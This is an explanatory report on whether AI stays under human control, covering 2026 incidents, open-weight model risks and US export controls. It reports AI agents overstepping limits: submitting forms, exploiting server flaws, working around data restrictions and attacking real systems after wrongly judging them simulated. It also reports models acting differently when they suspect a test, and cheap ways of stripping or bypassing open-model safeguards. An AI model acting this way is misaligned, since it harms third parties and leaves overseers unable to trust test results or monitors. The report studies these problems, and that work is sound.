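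Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. Limits set in advance cover only the actions their author thinks of. No overseer noticed the gap at the time, and only a spam check on someone else's website stopped the model.

The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic published on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw on a server or worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It turned off live internet access for all its internal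 evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

Much of what the public knows about these failures comes from the companies responsible, which may not find or publish everything. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that independent researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had attacked another software service, RubyGems, in May. It also mentions a case in which Google's Gemini left an outside company's test environment and hacked several firms, so the problem extends beyond one or two developers.

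### Models that suspect a test

Nobody can watch everything a model does, so overseers rely heavily on testing it before release. A test is less informative if the model can recognise it, because the model may then behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

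A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would otherwise. For a narrower measure, Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) takes these figures from the company's own report on the model and objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices were better or worse as a result, or by how much. The objection is fair, because without that information nobody can correct the test results for the model's suspicion.

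A model may behave well in tests and badly afterwards, but it can also do the reverse if it treats real people as part of a test. In July AISI asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual anti-hacking safeguards turned off. In 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

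AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. They therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model had reasoned that nothing was real.

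This also matters for monitoring, because the monitor is often another AI that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. Bad reasons in that text can mislead the monitor and any person who reads it later. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable, and concluded that many of them are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

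### Signs of improvement

Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But the two organizations disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the newer models' awareness that they are being evaluated. Until someone can separate these explanations, it is uncertain whether the improvement extends beyond the tests.

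The evidence on safeguards is firmer. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running without the protections that customers' models have. OpenAI later found that, in the same kind of test, ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce how often a model compromised infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Its automatic review system would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check Anthropic has since built that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI paused its riskiest tests after its own incident. By October it had resumed most of its work with tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

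Serious incidents also seem to be rare. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. That is about one in 47,000. The later search of 481 million transcripts turned up only one other incident as severe, which Anthropic had already found. In all four, the testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and says that Claude never tried to hide the evidence and sometimes tried to stop the task.

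Anthropic's one in 47,000 is hard to compare with AISI's nine in 43 because AISI deliberately gave one aggressive model internet access, whereas Anthropic counted runs in which Claude could have obtained it. Both figures come from hacking tests, so neither shows how often AI misbehaves in general. Both also include only the misbehavior that somebody noticed. Anthropic's first review missed the fourth incident, which happened in January and came to light in August.

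### What the record shows about "always"

If "always under human control" means that no AI system ever acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, events in 2026 have already disproved it. The claim would be false even if incidents were very rare. At a rate of one serious incident in 47,000 tasks, a developer whose agents carry out a million tasks a day would have about 21 incidents a day. That rate comes from hacking tests without safeguards and is surely too high for ordinary work, but a rate a hundred times lower would still mean an incident roughly every five days.

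A more modest promise, that people can always regain control, fits the record better. OpenAI shut down the tests once it understood what had happened, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. Governments can also check part of this promise by measuring how long a failure goes unnoticed. In the Hugging Face case, the alert that exposed the agents came 11 days after they reached the internet. The Philadelphia police waited 81 days, and Anthropic's fourth incident went undiscovered for about seven months.

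Regaining control was relatively easy for OpenAI because it ran the research model on its own computers and nobody else had the weights.

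## Can a model stay under human control once anyone can download it?

If OpenAI had published the weights of its research model, shutting the model down would have stopped only the company's own copies. Other people's copies would have kept running until those people chose to stop them, and OpenAI would not have known how many copies there were.

Publishing a model's weights moves most of the control over it from the developer to whoever downloads them, whether a thief or a bank in Nairobi with its own copy of Kimi K3.

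### What the bank gains and Moonshot loses

The bank can switch off its own copy, but nobody can switch off every copy at once. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts how Anthropic disabled two closed models for every customer worldwide in June, after a US government order about foreign users. No developer could do that to a model people had already downloaded.

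According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, strengthen the safeguards and choose who has access.

The bank, by contrast, can see more than before. It runs the model on its own machines, so its customers' letters stay there and it can record everything the model does. Its engineers can also study the model's internal workings, which a closed service would not allow. But they still can't tell from billions of numbers how the model will handle an unusual letter, and they usually can't check what it learned from, because few developers publish their training data.

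Publishing a model doesn't give its overseers more time or skill, and the bank now needs people who can secure and test the model as well as use it. Securing and testing a model can be hard. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu), repeatedly ignored instructions in some tests by the security firm Irregular. A bank that finds this problem in its own copy has to solve it largely alone.

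Limits on what an agent can reach work best after a model is published, because they are outside the model. A daily limit on payments works the same whoever holds the weights. In Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face argues that "safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model", including the agent's permissions and the isolated environment it runs in. This is good advice for a bank running its own agent, but a thief will give his agent every permission he can, so the only limits on it are his victims' defences.

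Moonshot can fix a fault and publish a new version, but it can't make anyone install it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) lists the inability to recall a released model among the main risks of open weights. The bank also benefits from this, because it can keep using the version it tested.

Accountability depends on who the user is. Kenya's regulators can find a licensed bank and demand its records, but someone who misuses a downloaded model may leave nothing except traces on the victim's computers. If the model were closed, the developer would also have the person's account, payment and history of requests.

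Many people who use open-weight models pay a hosting company to run them instead of downloading them, often because they lack the hardware. Hall cites a Mozilla report which found that Chinese open-weight models made up seven of the ten most used in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services. A host can watch for abuse and cut customers off, much as a developer can. But its customers can switch to a less careful host or run the model on their own hardware.

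### Safeguards last only while the user wants them

A model's built-in refusals come with the weights, but users can remove them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) found Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open models it had tested, but added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are.

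Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's analysis of the model. After one person pays this once, they can share the altered copy for free.

People can often get past a model's safeguards without altering the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and benefits if open models look dangerous. AISI, which has no such interest, also reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, refused a task, AISI's testers simply tried again a few times.

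Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open model was four to seven months behind the best closed one at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Weak safeguards on the open model would matter less if the gap were years, because defenders would have had that long to prepare for what it could do.

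The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. A technically minded novice could do eighteen of them, and eight needed an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well as closed models from February.

The upper figure comes mainly from "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released a little under seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. The simulations also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they measure how well a model attacks a company that isn't watching for intruders. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the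 open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

Other measurements give similar results, with some disagreement. In July, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, judged GLM-5.2 equal to a closed model from six months earlier in general ability and to one from four months earlier in hacking (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index by the research group Epoch AI and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, in general ability, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December and Ergo, an American open model from Amazon, was 177 days behind. These figures depend on the tests chosen, so the difference between 93 days and seven months is not evidence of a trend.

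AISI ran another test in December, using three new simulated networks with stronger security. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's model did about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June, though neither completed the hardest network. Moonshot had launched its model in October and published the weights in November, so the gap was still about four or five months. But closed models had improved enormously in the spring, and since the gap has held steady, open models have now made much the same jump. For a company with old software, what attackers can do now matters more than how far open models lag behind closed ones.

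### What governments found in Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model together and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

One test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The best closed models reached that outcome on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

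The institutes also ran K3 on The Last Ones, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gives it access and tells it to attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

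UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. For the comparison, they also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure those models' full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from them than the testers did.

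GLM-5.3 followed in August. On 17 September, CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues note. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests, it built a complete attack on Chrome's engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April as too dangerous, did so in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 had scored zero. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are too small to show which is better, but GLM-5.3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2.

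Testers without Anthropic's commercial interest found the same jump in capability. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Completing an attack at least once is also little evidence of how reliably the model could do so.

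### The South Korean breaches

On 30 September 2026, news broke that hackers had broken into several South Korean banks. Two weeks later, the country's Financial Services Commission had counted 16 affected firms, including banks, lenders and cryptocurrency businesses, and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89 (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*).

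After attacks on South Korean banks, investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese tool that uses AI to scan for flaws and work out a route through them. It was made for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weak points. The American security firm CrowdStrike attributes the attacks to an unidentified hacker, probably a Chinese speaker, who combined ARTEX with large language models, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026).

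Officials have been careful about how much the AI did. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that the regulator speaks of "suspected" attacks by AI agents, and that President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs of agents in at least some of them. Traces of a tool show that the hacker used it, but not how many decisions he left to it or whether he could have broken in without it. He may not have needed much help, because regulators who reviewed 555 financial firms found security deficiencies at 130 of them.

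The breaches also don't clearly show harm from open weights alone, because the hacker may also have used a closed model. The Korea Times tagged its article on CrowdStrike's report with both open and closed products, including GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Code. If the hacker did use both, keeping a model closed did not prevent its misuse, but it did leave the developer with an account it could suspend and records it could search. Z.ai would have neither for a copy of GLM-5.3 on the hacker's own computer.

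### How much harm does a release add?

The Korean case shows why it is hard to blame a particular model for a particular crime. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by a question that should be easier to answer: how much harm does a model's release add beyond what people could already do with existing tools? They call this added harm the model's marginal risk. To assess it, an analyst picks one specific threat and works out how serious it is without open models and what defences already exist. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Most of the earlier studies of open models' dangers that the team checked had left out some of these steps.

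Firefox's code is public, so when its developers fix a security flaw, anyone can read the fix before the next update delivers it to users. In the meantime, an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and use it against people who don't yet have the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a 2026 report for Epoch AI, Jaeho Lee found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim would have to click only once.

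Skilled people could already do this by hand, but few have the skill, and updates usually arrive before they finish. GLM-5.3 weakens both protections. Earlier open models were far less capable, judging by GLM-5.2's score of zero on Anthropic's harder test, and Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. The release of GLM-5.3 therefore probably added a good deal to what a criminal with $1,000 and no specialist could do.

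Firefox's developers can respond by releasing updates sooner after a fix is written, or by using the model to find flaws first. That will do little for people who put off updates for weeks. The estimate also assumes that some criminals would carry out such attacks if a model supplied the skill they lack. Lee's experiment shows that the attacks work and what they cost, but not how many people will try them.

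The same method gave a much more reassuring result in 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and their colleagues, who included automated searches for software flaws among their examples, thought the marginal risk from open models was low. They were probably right about the models of the time, which were poor at finding such flaws. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, has also had to reconsider. Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes October's wave of critical software flaws as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He sees the strain on the people who respond to attacks as "the system working", so he is not despairing.

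Improvement can also make the marginal risk of a release fall. Once criminals have GLM-5.3, another open model of equal ability gives them almost nothing new, so its developer can truthfully say that the release adds little risk. This is a weakness of using marginal risk as a basis for rules. If an attack costs $35,000 to prepare and each new open model cuts the cost by 30%, no single release looks decisive, but after ten the attack costs about $1,000. An assessor who compares each model only with the one before it will approve all ten. It would be better to also compare each release with what was available on a fixed earlier date.

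### Making open models safer to publish

Nobody can recall a published model, so developers have to do most of the useful safety work before publication. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that people can get less of it out of the model.

This approach probably works badly for hacking, because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. According to Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3*, the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" during further training meant mostly to improve its coding. A developer can't remove that ability without making the product worse. The approach works better for knowledge that ordinary users rarely need. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered biological-weapons material out of a small model's training data, and the effect withstood much more retraining than earlier safeguards had. But the model could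 still use dangerous information supplied in a request.

Other researchers try to build safeguards that resist modification, so that anyone who retrains the model to remove its refusals also damages its abilities or gives up before succeeding. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two early methods in 2024 and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. Such a safeguard has to withstand everyone who ever holds a copy, including any techniques they later invent, and its developer can't strengthen it after release.

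A developer can also assume that the safeguards will fail and test what would happen. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. That version was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered, and the company decided that release was acceptable. This test is much more informative than checking whether the published version refuses bad requests, because a determined criminal won't use that version. But because the test measures marginal risk, it becomes easier to pass as other models improve. It also measures only what OpenAI's staff could get out of the model in 2025, and someone with better tools may get more out of the same weights in 2028.

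Delaying the release of a model's weights gives defenders time to find and repair flaws in software. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing because the model had become so much better at finding and exploiting flaws, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. A longer delay lets defenders do more. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for several months before comparable open models appeared, and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Somebody still has to write each repair, and millions of people may have to install it. A delay would do more good if the developer tied it to progress on those repairs instead of to a date.

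People who can't run a large model at home can rent the hardware for an afternoon, so the hardware requirement is a weaker safeguard than it is sometimes taken to be. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, far too much for a home computer's graphics card. But AISI estimated that one full attempt at its 32-step network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Hosting companies could detect some of this misuse if they monitored their customers, but a thief would then look for a host that didn't, or buy the machines himself if the crime paid well enough.

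## How does the United States use security powers to stop AI crossing its borders?

The United States began by using export controls on physical goods shipped abroad, and has since tried to control things that never leave the country. Its controls have had three targets: the chips that train and run models, the weights, and access to a closed model that stays on its developer's machines. A Chinese AI company that can't get a US licence for chips can rent them instead, as can a thief who can't buy the hardware to run a model.

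The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses.

### Chips

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for sending the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules a year later, after the chipmaker Nvidia had designed products that fell just under the limits. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the aim is to restrict the computing power that companies headquartered in China can use to develop and run frontier models, for both military and civilian purposes.

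The United States has loosened the controls as well as tightened them. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, it now reviews some applications case by case if the exporter can certify, among other things, that American buyers have enough chips and that safeguards against remote use are in place.

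The export controls had an obvious gap, because a data centre in Malaysia could buy the chips and rent them over the internet to a company in Hangzhou. In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that they needed a licence if the chips were for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips went to another country. This requirement did not cover a Malaysian-owned data centre with Chinese customers.

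A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers that data centre. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of what BIS calls total processing performance. BIS scores a chip by multiplying its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them. A start-up in Hangzhou could still rent a few hundred, but training a frontier model takes many thousands.

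BIS also anticipated some ways around the limit. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work between two buildings. An owner who bought the chips for another purpose needs a licence before using them to serve Chinese customers above the limit. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence for the chips whoever their customers are, though BIS exempts qualifying American-owned buyers.

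The rule attaches the duty to the chip, a physical item that the United States already controlled wherever it went, rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. This gives the rule a stronger legal basis than a ban on remote use alone would have, although Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about earlier data-centre deals contestable.

The government's rule on remote access is meant to stop Chinese companies from remotely using AI chips that can't be shipped to them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan in *US curbs China's remote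 access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). The public may comment on the rule until January, two months after it took effect.

### Model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added model weights to the list of controlled items. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips about nine and a half months at 40% of their top speed. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights outside the United States and a group of close allies.

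BIS exempted open-weight models, however much computing power had gone into them, because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because a licence can't protect capabilities that anyone can get by downloading an open model. Under this marginal-risk reasoning, each better open model would have shrunk the set of closed models under control.

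No developer ever had to comply with the rule. The main compliance date was 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would repeal it, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". BIS did not remove the control on weights from its regulations until the chip rule of November 2026, although many accounts date the repeal to the 2025 announcement.

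### The order to Anthropic

Thirteen months after promising not to enforce a control on model weights, the same administration went much further than that control. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted defenders. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards through prompting. The government learned of their report.

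The two sides disagree about what happened next. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly used export controls as a last resort against a company that had put its product before safety. He said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), a source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a threat to national security.

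On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence, until further notice, to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". A breach could bring criminal as well as civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

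Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. BIS can use one to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually involves. BIS had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

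Lutnick cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm finds some factual basis for claiming such a risk, given how well the models could hack, but it knows of no precedent for applying the regulation to people in every country.

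A "foreign person" here includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order allowed an American in Toronto to use Fable but not a Canadian in Seattle. Anthropic could see a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these reveals nationality. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to identify foreign persons, it switched off both models for everyone. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American laboratories at up to 70%, so a lasting order would have locked many engineers out of the model they were supposed to repair.

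Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company supported a government power to block unsafe models, provided that a statute set a transparent and fair process for it, but argued that the bypass was trivial. Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could produce the one demonstration attack in Amazon's report.

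If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result, and the government never published its evidence. Officials also couldn't be sure on 12 June that a bypass shown on minor flaws would fail on serious ones. That uncertainty might justify a pause of a few days, but it is a weaker reason for a worldwide ban with no stated standard for ending it.

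The ban ended through negotiation. On 26 June, Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research.

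Meanwhile, a customer sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It had almost no other argument available, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency. Legion dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Legion's lawyer as saying that the case was about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning", which no judge has decided.

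### Is a model's reply an export?

Suppose an accountant in Nairobi and a Kenyan student in Boston each ask Fable to check a spreadsheet. If Anthropic exports anything to the accountant, it is an ordinary export, because it is sent abroad. The student is in the United States, so the Commerce Department has to rely on the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's country. In both cases Anthropic sends only the answer, and the model's weights stay on its servers.

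Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the word "release". BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal something about the technology, and that theoretical or potential access is not enough. Someone who types a question into Fable sees none of its weights, source code or design. BIS had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions are still on BIS's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS didn't have that power.

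These are good arguments, though the last is the weakest, since legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt. An agency can also change its position, and the software that companies rented in 2009 could not write code to attack a bank.

The government could reply that repeated access amounts to release because a rival can extract part of the technology through distillation, as Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. But the US deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the version of a program that computers run and people can hardly read. It does so even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, the readable version that programmers write. *Harvard Law Review* argues that if the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing object code a release, it shouldn't make a chat with Fable one either.

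The analogy is imperfect, because a large company needs far less skill to distil a model than to reconstruct a complex program. But distillation takes a huge number of questions. The risk of distillation might justify limiting how many answers a foreign customer may collect, or banning customers who harvest them, but it does little to show that Anthropic exported its technology when it checked one spreadsheet.

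A more promising theory treats the model's answer as the export, rather than the model itself. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item. If Fable gave the accountant working instructions for a controlled radar component, Anthropic would have sent that information abroad, just as if an engineer had emailed it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law clearly covers such answers, and that the developer is the exporter even if the user tricked the model. It describes a test by the Law Reform Institute in which models from four leading American developers all produced information that probably falls under the stricter US controls on weapons technology. The testers asked for the information without trying to get round any safeguards. They didn't test the answers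 by building anything, so some of the information may have been wrong.

This theory gives Commerce a narrower power than the one it used. Lutnick restricted two whole models without naming any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. Almost nothing people ask of Fable involves radar or attack software. To ban all of it, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

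Rozenshtein thinks export controls apply most clearly to weights, since they are the technology itself. A control on them would stop Anthropic from sending Fable's weights to a data centre in Nairobi or showing them to a Kenyan engineer in San Francisco without a licence. It wouldn't affect the accountant or the student. The law is therefore clearer about people inside the company than about its customers, whom the government was worried about.

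### Published models and "informational materials"

If Anthropic posted Fable's weights on the internet for anyone to download, US export controls would largely cease to apply to them. Under the regulations, BIS cannot control most technology and software once someone has published it, meaning made it available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further.

As a result, the law has the most effect on models that somebody still controls. Lutnick could affect every user of Fable with one letter because Anthropic could switch the model off, which the publisher of an open model can't do. Khawam argues that controls at the right chokepoints can still help with open models. Computing power is the most obvious candidate, because a large open model still needs advanced chips, and the November rule covers those chips whatever model runs on them.

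*Harvard Law Review* suggests that Anthropic itself could have used the publication exclusion, since so many people were using Fable. This looks doubtful, because customers could use Fable but had no copy of it to pass on. Its answers also don't become public just because the service is public, since the model generates each one for a single user.

BIS wrote the exclusion and can narrow it. It did so in 2020 for files that a computer-controlled machine can use to make a gun. Posting these files online now requires a licence, even if they are free. BIS could try the same with the weights of models above some level of ability, but it would then face free speech challenges in court.

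The president's sanctions powers have a similar gap. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Treasury can forbid dealings with foreigners, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But an amendment to the Act stops the government from using it to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings, in any format. In 2020, two federal judges blocked parts of the first Trump administration's ban on the video app TikTok, partly because of this amendment. Legion made the same argument about Fable. Model weights are less like films than TikTok videos are, and no court has decided whether they count as informational materials. Export controls rest on a different statute without this limit, which is probably one reason Commerce acted and the Treasury didn't.

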